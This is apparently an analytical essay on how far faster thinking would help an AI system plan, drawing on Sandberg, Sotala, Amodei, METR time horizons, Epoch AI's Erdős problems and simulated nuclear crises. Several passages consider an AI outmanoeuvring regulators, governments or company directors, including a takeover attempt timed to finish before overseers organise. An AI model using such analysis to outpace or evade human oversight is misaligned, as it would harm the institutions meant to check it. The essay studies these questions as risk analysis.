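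A very fast mind would therefore have to be physically small. Suppose a signal must make a round trip between any two of its parts in what would feel like a fifth of a second to a person thinking at that speed. At a million times human speed, the parts would have to be within about 20 metres of one another, while at 100 times they could be 200 kilometres apart. So for the speed-ups that seem plausible in the next decade or so, the speed of light is a minor constraint within one country.

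Slow machinery is a bigger obstacle. Sandberg notes that the response time of many physical systems grows with size, so a fast controller has to wait to see the effect of its last command. During a container ship's 30-day voyage, a system running at 100 times human speed could do about eight years of human-speed thinking, but the ship would not arrive any sooner.

Sandberg's third physical limit is that the more often a sensor takes a reading, the less signal it collects for each one, until random noise drowns it out. A planner that watches sales figures faces the same limit. Suppose an online shop makes 10,000 sales a day and its owner wants to know whether a price rise has cut sales by 3%. Random variation in a count of n sales is about √n. In a single minute the shop makes about seven sales, give or take two or three, so a 3% fall is too small to detect. For the fall to be twice as large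 as the noise, the shop needs about 4,400 sales, which takes almost 11 hours however fast the planner thinks.

A planner can get around this limit by gathering more signal at once. A marketplace with 1,000 times as many sales would provide the answer in about 40 seconds. Sandberg concludes that fast computation helps small systems in intense environments more than large systems that depend on weak, uncertain signals. An advertising exchange is an example of the first kind, while foreign policy is closer to the second because a government may give only a few real clues to its intentions in a year.

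### Too many branches

Searching faster adds little depth to a plan, because the number of possible sequences of moves multiplies with every step. If every step offers b options and a system can search k times as many sequences as before, it can look log k ÷ log b steps further ahead. With ten options at each step, a thousandfold increase in search adds only three steps.

The best reply is that a planner with good judgement doesn't search every branch. Suppose a planner can examine a million sequences and has ten options at each step. It can look six steps ahead if it searches every option, or 12 if it can discard seven of the ten at a glance. Looking 12 steps ahead without discarding any would take a millionfold speed-up.

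Human experts work much like this. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) draws on research into how firefighters make decisions. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and usually knows what to do without comparing options. Novices try to reason through everything and often do badly because they can't tell which details matter.

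Computers can also solve some problems without trying most of the possibilities. Sandberg's example is 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must set many on-off switches to satisfy every condition on a list, each involving three switches. A hundred switches have about 10^30 possible settings, and a computer that tried them one by one would need to be a thousand times faster to handle ten more switches in the same time. No known method solves every such puzzle efficiently, but engineers routinely use programs that solve the ones that come up in circuit design by exploiting patterns common in practical problems.

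A planner needs practice and feedback to learn which possible sequences of actions to ignore. The Go program AlphaGo studied human games and then played against itself. Sotala estimates that its versions trained for perhaps a year in total, yet it beat Lee Sedol, who had been a professional since 1995. Speed produced good judgement in this case because a computer can play out a game of Go exactly and determine who won.

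Many professions lack feedback of this kind. In a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Sotala reproduces, chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters perform well, while court judges, stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. An analyst may never find out whether an assessment was right, and the next case may be quite different. A fast AI system planning around a foreign government would face the same difficulty. It could discard the one option that mattered, and searching the remaining options thoroughly would not make up for that.

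### Forecasts that run out

A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially as a forecaster looks further ahead. If the error doubles every d days, the forecast remains useful for:

horizon = d × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ error at the start)

If the error doubles every day and the forecaster can tolerate 1,000 times the error in today's measurements, the forecast is useful for about ten days. Doubling the instruments' precision adds one day, so adding ten days takes instruments about a thousand times as precise.

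The formula for how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted doesn't include thinking speed. At 100 times the speed, a forecast that takes ten hours to calculate would take six minutes, which helps if it is needed soon. Once the forecast is ready in time, more speed doesn't make it reach further ahead. Extra computing power can reduce errors that come from a crude model, but Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, expects even extremely powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only marginally further ahead than people and computers do now.

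The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence used a broader version of this argument against the idea of superintelligence. In the passage that Sotala quotes, Lawrence argues that exact simulation needs exponentially more computation the further ahead forecasters look, and that the simplified models they use instead accumulate errors. Past some point, he writes, more computing power "doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates". He concludes that this fundamentally limits how intelligent any decision can be.

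Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile launch or Robert Mugabe's departure as president of Zimbabwe. The organisers graded the forecasts by Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.5 for someone who always answers 50%. At the end of the first year, the best participants, or "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

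If political events followed the chaos formula exactly, tripling the horizon from 10 days to 30 would require measurements a million times more precise. The superforecasters had no such advantage, and most of the questions were outside their expertise. So the ordinary forecasters must have been using their information poorly. This is good evidence against Lawrence's suggestion that unpredictability leaves little room to improve on human judgement.

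The superforecasters' success is weaker evidence that speed would help. Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other forecasters, and some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. They broke questions into parts, looked for several ways an event could happen, and distinguished a 3% chance from a 4% chance. A fast system could do all this for thousands of questions at once, but it would first need the skill to do it well. Sotala also expects a larger working memory to help, because people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes.

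The result may not extend to other kinds of question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* warns that weather information goes out of date in days, while climate information stays useful for decades. Tetlock's earlier study of long-range political forecasts found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, take this as a sign that nobody can forecast large historical developments over such periods. They argue that nobody could have predicted the twentieth century if it depended on whether the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male.

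Speed may be more useful after a surprise. Nobody in the tournament showed that they could predict an event like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner argue that good forecasters can answer the questions that follow, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. Sotala considers a single plan that covers every possibility "surely impossible". He expects an AI system to do better by adapting to events faster than its opponents, as a strong chess player does without working out the whole game in advance.

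### Experiments and other people

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His *Thinkism*, published in The Technium, argues against a scenario much like Yudkowsky's, in which an AI gets from protein design to molecular machinery within days. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Scientists need new data from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

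This is a convincing objection to instant results, but it doesn't support Kelly's further claim that readers can relax because the rapid transformation some people expect will never arrive. He accepts that AI would speed up science, and a process that used to take 30 years could take three without anyone skipping an experiment. He also underestimates how much a system can learn from existing data. AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by learning from structures that scientists had already measured.

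*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 post on the EA Forum, applies the same objection to an AI that seeks power over governments. Such a system would need energy, raw materials, factories, permits and probably lawyers, and the author thinks getting these would take years or decades. One commenter replied that self-copying machines could double in number every 100 seconds and extract enough uranium from the sea for a million missiles in about two hours. Another looked up the concentration of uranium in seawater, which is so low that one bomb would require almost two cubic kilometres of water and a million would require about half the Mediterranean. The machines would have to move all that water however quickly they could copy themselves.

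Amodei treats the question as an economist might. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains nothing by training more pilots. He suggests asking, in the same way, what else a task needs once intelligence is plentiful, and lists five things that could hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people all take their own time, and so does existing software.
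- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict or untangle.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments can block a technology that works, as he says happened with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

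Amodei expects the first four to weaken over time. A clever enough system might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or find ways to shorten clinical trials. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, far faster than usual, and he thinks roughly two months would have been enough.

Dario Amodei predicts that millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold gain. He is very sceptical that they could fit a century of progress into one year, because researchers need the results of some experiments before they can design others. In Amdahl's terms, a tenfold gain means that about a tenth of the original time remains, whatever the systems do. Amodei has experience in biology, so his forecast is an informed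 guess, but he also runs a company that sells AI.

### Ways around the waiting

A fast planner could try to replace experiments with simulations. This works best when the rules are known exactly, as in Go, or when the simulation is the real thing, as when a programmer tests code by running it. Sotala adds that an AI system could test its predictions of human behaviour against the huge record of online conversations without talking to anyone. But he acknowledges that the system can simulate people only as well as it already understands them. Kelly similarly points out that a computer can run a model of a cell very quickly, but biologists still have to check the model against real cells, which grow at their usual speed.

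So simulation is most useful for reducing the number of real tests. If the 60 days of waiting in the supplier example consisted of six ten-day tests, and a simulation made four of them unnecessary, a system running at 100 times human speed would finish in 20.4 days instead of 60.4. If the simulation was misleading and two of those four tests turned out to be necessary, it would take 40.4 days.

Another approach is to run trials in parallel. Amodei thinks many discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so laboratories could pursue them at the same time. This is harder when each trial depends on the last. For example, a project might have four rounds of testing, each lasting three months and offering ten possible designs. If researchers test the ten designs in each round and build on the best, they need 40 trials and a year. Because of the branching problem, finishing in three months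 would require testing all 10,000 combinations at once, with enough laboratory space to do so.

Parallel trials also need many similar subjects, such as ten groups of customers who each see a different version of an advertisement. A company negotiating with a single regulator can make only one opening offer, so it can't try several and keep the one that works best.

Choosing a different plan can save far more time. Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same, but a faster thinker may prefer a task that requires more thinking. Suppose the company could avoid changing supplier by rewriting its product's software to work with parts already in its warehouse. The rewrite would take 200 days of thought and two days of testing.

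| Plan | Thought | Waiting | Total at human speed | Total at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change supplier | 40 days | 60 days | 100 days | 60.4 days |
| Rewrite the software | 200 days | 2 days | 202 days | 4 days |

Human managers would change supplier, because that takes them half as long as rewriting the software. A fast AI system would rewrite the software and finish in one twenty-fifth of the time the managers need, even though Amdahl's law would limit its speedup to 1.67 times if it changed supplier instead. A regulator that estimates an AI system's speed from how people pursue the same goal could therefore be badly wrong.

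Faster thinking helps only if the goal can be reached by digital means. A system can move money, write code and send messages quickly, but it can't win an election before polling day. Digital actions can also take longer than expected, because banks may hold large payments and platforms may limit how often an account can post.

### Which plans each limit affects most

The table gives a rough judgement for five kinds of plan.

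| Plan | Main limit | What thinking 100 times faster would change |
|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in a piece of software | Branching | A great deal, because the system can test each idea at once and learn which ones to skip |
| Adjust prices on a large online marketplace | Too little signal | A great deal, until the system changes prices faster than sales can show the effect |
| Develop a drug | Experiments that depend on one another | The number of failed rounds, but hardly the length of each one |
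| Get a law passed | Other people's decisions | The quality of the drafts and arguments, but not the parliamentary calendar |
| Prepare for a political crisis three years away | Prediction | The first plan very little, and the response to each surprise much more |

In many serious plans, faster thinking would help more at some stages than at others. An attempt to take over a company might begin with a week of fast trading and end with a shareholders' vote two months later. Thinking faster would help most during the week of trading. By the time of the vote, the directors would have had two months to notice the attempt and organise against it, unless the trades had already given the buyer a majority of the votes.

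## Experiments on how much extra thinking time improves plans

Calculations like Amdahl's law give an upper limit on the gain from faster thinking, but only experiments can show how much of that gain a real planner gets. Researchers usually let a program think longer about a problem and check whether its answer improves. In nearly all of these experiments, they change how much computation the program may use and keep its speed the same.

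### When more computation can stand in for more speed

Suppose a program solves 50% of a set of problems when it has ten minutes for each, and 60% when it has 100 minutes. On hardware ten times faster, it could do the longer reasoning in ten minutes, so it should solve 60% in that time. In this case, a longer run on slow hardware is a fair test of what the program would achieve on faster hardware.

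Extra thinking time can stand in for faster thinking only if nothing else changes while the program thinks. A general who spends ten days on a battle plan instead of one gives the enemy nine more days to move, while a general who thinks ten times faster does the same thinking in one day. An experiment that gave the general more days would therefore underestimate the value of speed. The substitution also fails if researchers run ten copies side by side and keep the best answer, because that measures parallel capacity instead of speed.

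Many recent experiments limit spending as well as time. The amount of thinking a system can do is then:

steps of thought = the smaller of (speed × time allowed) and (budget ÷ price per step)

A faster system gets more steps only if time runs out before money does. If the money runs out first, the system reaches the same answer sooner.

### Search in a board game

Board games are convenient for measuring the value of thinking because the rules are fixed and it's clear who won. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Jones trained many programs with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move.

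The computation a program needed grew exponentially with its standard of play, so each equal improvement required multiplying the computation by the same factor. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) estimates from Jones's data that, on small boards, playing strength, measured by the odds of winning, grows roughly as training computation to the power of 1.3. Doubling the computation would then multiply a program's odds of winning by 2^1.3, or about 2.5, and it would beat the earlier version in about 71% of games. This is a gain of about 157 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

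That figure is for computation during training, whereas a planner facing a deadline can only add computation during play. But Jones found that the two are interchangeable over a wide range. With ten times as much training, a program could cut its search during play by a similar factor and still play equally well. Doubling the search should therefore also be worth very roughly 150 points, although this is inferred from the trade-off between training and search, not measured directly.

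Preparation can also help the slower side. If one Hex program can search ten times as much per move, a rival can cancel most of that advantage by training about ten times as much beforehand. An institution that can't match an AI system's speed might similarly make up some of the difference by preparing, if it correctly anticipates the situation it will face.

If each doubling of thinking time adds a constant 150 points, each extra minute adds less than the one before. A program that goes from one minute a move to two gains 150 points. It then needs two more minutes to gain the next 150 and four more to gain the 150 after that.

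Eventually each doubling must add less, too. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) examines Jones's results for programs that always searched 64 positions a move during training, so that only the amount of search during play varied. It measures their ratings against perfect play, which no program can beat. A thousandfold speed-up would add about 1,500 points at the constant rate, but it would add little to a program already close to perfect play. The paper also found that a curve whose slope can change accurately predicted results beyond the range it was fitted to. For a game with fixed rules, then, an experimenter can forecast the effect of more search without running it.

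Bigger boards made the same standard of play exponentially more expensive, which is the branching limit showing up in measurements.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. Because the tokens have to come in order, faster hardware would directly reduce the time this reasoning takes.

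Repeated sampling is a different way of spending computation. The model attempts the same problem several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and then a person or program chooses among the answers. All the attempts can run at once. If each one independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of including a correct answer. The extra attempts help a great deal if a checker can recognise the correct answer, but if someone has to pick an answer at random, the chance of success is still 10%.

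Forbidding a model to write out its reasoning before it answers is one way to see what that reasoning contributes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, estimates how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs under this restriction. The model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people somewhere between eight minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the test has few tasks hard enough to challenge the model, but it is still well ahead of the same project's forecast of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Better training can look like faster thinking, because a model that needs fewer written steps for the same problem will finish sooner on the same hardware.

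Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a small example of repeated attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran GPT-5 Pro, since overtaken by newer models, twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The runs used different software, so they weren't exact repeats. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so the second run added two. It solved four of the problems in both runs. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, the runs would have shared fewer than one on average. The model could reliably solve a few of the problems and had little chance on most of the others, which limits what further attempts can add.

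### Open problems with a fixed budget

Epoch AI's newer test uses problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Erdős posed hundreds of questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures that Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. A solution had to be a proof or disproof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

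Five AI models each made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra needed 15 hours and $218 for one solution, and 16 hours and $247 for the other.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. Altogether the model solved five of the conjectures at least once. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the fixed-budget run.

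| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Spending 11 times as much produced 2.5 times as many solutions. This doesn't reliably measure how much extra thinking helps, because Epoch AI varied both the software and the budget and tried some problems more often than others. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude only that "spending more finds more", and they call for a systematic test.

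An accounting problem created a cleaner comparison. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software charged it at the rates for an older, cheaper model. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had really spent $545 to $572. In that run Astra also disproved problem 1, at a true cost of $405, and Epoch AI excluded this solution from the score. So in the same run, with the same software, raising the budget from $300 to about $550 raised the number of solutions from two to three. One extra solution is thin evidence, but it does come from a longer attempt rather than a different setup. (The software also told Astra that it had more money left than it really did, which may have affected how it paced its work.)

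Most of the extra attempts achieved nothing. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures, two to five on each, and none succeeded. Ten of Astra's 14 successes were on problems 74 and 126, which it solved every time. More computation helped most on the few problems where an attempt could either succeed or fail.

The times and costs also show that the $300 budget constrained Astra more than the 72-hour limit did. Most successful attempts cost about $15 to $20 an hour, so the budget covered only 15 to 20 hours of work. A version of Astra that ran ten times faster at the same price per token would probably have solved the same two problems, perhaps in under two hours each. With a 12-hour limit and unlimited money, Astra would have missed both solutions counted in its official score, while a version twice as fast would have found them.

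Running copies in parallel can also shorten the wait. Astra's six solutions to problem 74 took between 5 and 19 hours, with an average of almost 11. If Epoch AI had started all six attempts together and stopped at the first success, it would have had a solution after about 5 hours, roughly half the average wait, but would have used almost three times as many hours of computer work. Copies can save time even on a task that nobody knows how to divide, because one of them may try the right approach early.

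The scores probably understate Astra's mathematical ability, since a correct argument can take an enormous amount of work to write in Lean. An earlier AI system's 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines of Lean code to formalise, largely because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model with a limited budget can find the key idea and still run out before it finishes the formal proof.

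People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. So a problem that no model solved at $300 in September might still be solvable a few weeks later. But the 17 solutions came from different systems with different budgets, so they don't separate the effect of longer thinking from that of better models.

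### METR's time horizon

Writing proofs in Lean is unusual work. METR, a research organisation, tests AI systems mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and reports the results as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed, or estimates the time where it has no reliable measurements. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. Such a curve can be written as:

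chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, and it is always shorter. With b equal to 1, for example, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. Somebody planning an operation in which no mistake is acceptable would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

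METR counts only tasks that people can't easily divide, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair can reveal a fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A longer horizon is therefore evidence that a system can carry out a long series of steps that depend on one another, as any strategic plan requires. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, but it doesn't report exact times.

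Repeated attempts help here about as much as they did in mathematics. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could rerun the model and recognise a success would raise its score from about half to about two-thirds, after which more attempts would add almost nothing.

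A horizon can't be measured reliably unless the test includes enough tasks that the system fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR later added a warning to its tracker that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

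Errors in the human times also affect the horizon estimates. One correction that METR (2026) tried would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although the true reduction could be anything from nothing to 60%. The 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%. Horizons differ far more between kinds of work. In another note, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer visually, and a horizon of only about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee in the real world.

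METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

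OpenAI's records of its own research work show more modest results. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He blames the use of tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

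He is probably right about the current gap, because succeeding half the time on tasks of under four hours is far from succeeding half the time on week-long tasks. His claim that real-world ability is also growing much more slowly is less certain. In March, OpenAI's agents had succeeded on only 23% and 13% of tasks of the same two lengths, and the company warned that its staff may have given the agents different kinds of work as the models improved. If staff gave them harder tasks, the success rates would understate the progress.

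### People and agents with the same growing budget

A time horizon measures an agent's ability by how long people need for the same tasks, but it doesn't show what either could do with more time. METR's RE-Bench (2024) tested that directly on seven machine-learning research problems, such as making a program run faster. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR designed the problems so that most experts could make progress in eight hours.

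With two hours each, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents found the easy improvements quickly and then gained little from more time, while the experts kept learning from what they had tried. A speed advantage would have helped those agents most on short problems, because much of the extra thinking on long ones would have been wasted.

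Those agents are now several generations old. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a newer comparison that METR proposed in 2026, the "expenditure horizon". This is the amount of spending at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that amount.

METR applied the idea to a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two of the most active contributors helped METR estimate that people need about 16 hours of work, costing around $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve an already highly optimised entry. GPT-5.5 increased its speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged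 from $0 to $3,300.

The pattern from 2024 still held for these models on this problem. They did relatively well on small budgets and fell behind people on larger ones. But this is a single contest, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The contributors also said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A fast system could discard such ideas sooner, but it would still have to train a model to test each one.

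### Judgement and opponents

A computer can check the results of Hex games, Lean proofs and METR's software tasks, but it can rarely check a strategic plan. Some of the tasks that METR added in November depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

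This weakens the case for generating many plans and choosing the best. A system that thinks 100 times faster than a person can write 100 plans for dealing with a regulator in the time a person takes to write one. But if it can't tell a good plan from a plausible bad one, the extra 99 plans may add little.

Most of these tests also lack opponents. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgment that none of its original tasks involved other autonomous agents, and that coordinating or competing with them would probably make tasks harder. Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's results show almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, because a system that can't finish long technical tasks alone would struggle in many jobs. But his objection is stronger for contests with institutions, where the opponent's reactions are the main difficulty.

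Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played 14 times. Nine games had no deadline within the story and could last up to 40 turns, while the other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns. Payne concludes that the models showed sophisticated strategic reasoning, and reports that none ever chose to give in completely.

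The deadlines limited how many turns the players had, and neither side could think faster than the other. The stories also differed between games, with the open-ended ones about alliances and shifts in power, and those with deadlines about resources, a first strike, a standoff or a regime's survival. If a model behaved more aggressively under a deadline, the story could have been the reason. A test of speed would need to keep the story the same and let one side reconsider its plan several times for each decision the other makes.

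*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous weapons led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The players were people, so the game is better evidence of how people handle fast weapons than of how well a fast system plans. It does suggest that a side can lose by acting quickly if its opponent has no time to see that the action was meant only as a warning.

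Forecasting tournaments could measure part of what is missing, because forecasts can be checked against real events. Organisers could enter the same AI model several times, with ten minutes, an hour or ten hours to think about each question, and give every entry the same news. If accuracy stopped improving after an hour, they would know that more speed didn't help on questions of that kind. But tournaments wouldn't test how well a model plans when others react to its plans. A regulator may change its rules as soon as it notices a company's plan, whereas a private forecast doesn't usually affect the outcome of an election.

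## Experiments on working memory and recall

More thinking time helps a planner only with the factors it considers, and people consider few at once. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people playing out a situation in their heads usually follow about three causes through about six changes. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* retells one of Klein's examples, about Poland's switch from socialism to a market economy. A professor forecast the effects fairly accurately by thinking through inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less expert forecasters named only inflation and unemployment, and mostly followed their political leanings.

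### Larger simulations

The professor expected unemployment to rise from under 1% to perhaps 10% as the government closed unproductive industries. Unemployment rose more slowly, probably because the government was less ruthless than it had promised. He could have added the government's caution to his next forecast as a fourth factor. Sotala argues that an AI system with a larger working memory could do the same with far more factors. Because its simulation would be explicit, the system could also inspect each assumption and correct the ones that led to a bad forecast. A superforecaster who weighed several reasons why Saudi Arabia might or might not cut oil production concluded only "Feels no-ish, 80%". The forecast was right, but nobody could have checked how the reasons combined.

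The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of factors. With n factors, there are:

pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Three factors form three pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations won't matter, so a planner who knows which ones to ignore needs far less memory.

Checking pairs doesn't require a large working memory either. One person checking a pair a minute would need about 82 hours to find every conflicting pair among a political party's 100 promises. A hundred copies of an AI system could finish in 50 minutes at the same speed, and each copy would only have to consider two promises at a time. A larger working memory is most useful when several factors matter only in combination. For example, a tax rise, a rail strike and a delayed budget might each be harmless alone but bring down a government if they all happen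 in the same month.

Sotala accepts that if a computer were simulating a human brain, adding RAM would not in itself enlarge the simulated person's working memory, which would still hold only four or five chunks. Sotala cites a hypothesis that people's working memories differ because some people are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information. If so, the limit depends on how a mind is organised, and engineers would have to improve the software to raise it.

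### How a language model looks back

Language models make it possible to test these ideas, because everything in the context window stays available to them. They use it through a process called attention. At each step, the model gives every earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain. If s is a token's score, then:

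weight of a token = e^s ÷ (the sum of e^s over all tokens)

Suppose the relevant token scores 10 points higher than all the others, which are tied. With 1,000 other tokens, it gets 96% of the weight. With 100,000 it gets 18%, and with a million, 2%. A model can compensate by learning to score important tokens higher, but the longer the text, the higher those scores must be to keep the same weight.

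Longer inputs also cost more money. In the standard design, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons. That is half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and half a trillion for a million tokens. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, developers pay $10 per million input tokens. At that rate, a planner that reread a million-token file in each of 400 planning rounds would spend $4,000, although OpenAI charges a separate rate for text it has already processed and stored.

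### N-back tests

Researchers have given language models the n-back task, a standard test of human working memory. The participant sees a stream of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. People get much worse as n grows, and they often report false matches for lures, which are letters that match one in a nearby but wrong position.

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave 15 models the task with sequences of 24 letters. The median score for telling matches from non-matches fell from 2.57 at one back to 0.91 at four back and 0.52 at six back, where zero means guessing. An unbiased participant with those scores would get roughly 90%, 68% and 60% of answers right if matches and non-matches were equally common. At two back, the models wrongly identified 79% of the lures that were one place off as matches, but only 4% of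 other non-matches.

All the letters were still in the models' input, so the errors weren't caused by forgetting. When a model missed a match, its attention was on the correct letter in 84% to 93% of cases. Gong then tried two changes to the models' internal processing. Focusing attention more sharply raised the score by only about 0.05, while partly erasing which letters appeared in the other positions raised it by 0.60. The other letters were interfering with the answer even when attention was on the right one. This fits Sotala's suggestion that working memory depends on separating relevant information from irrelevant information. The erasure isn't a remedy, because Gong had to know which letter was relevant before erasing the others.

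*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weak models often scored low on this task because they performed a different one, such as comparing each letter with the previous one instead of the one two back. Gong checked for this and found that it explained few of the failures. But the largest model in the experiment had 14 billion parameters (numbers set during training), and all 15 models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Today's leading models would probably do better if they could keep notes as they went.

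### Finding a fact and using it

In the simplest long-context test, the model has to recall one fact hidden in a long text. As models began to score nearly perfectly, researchers made the test harder. In OpenAI's eight-needle version, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, such as for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one.

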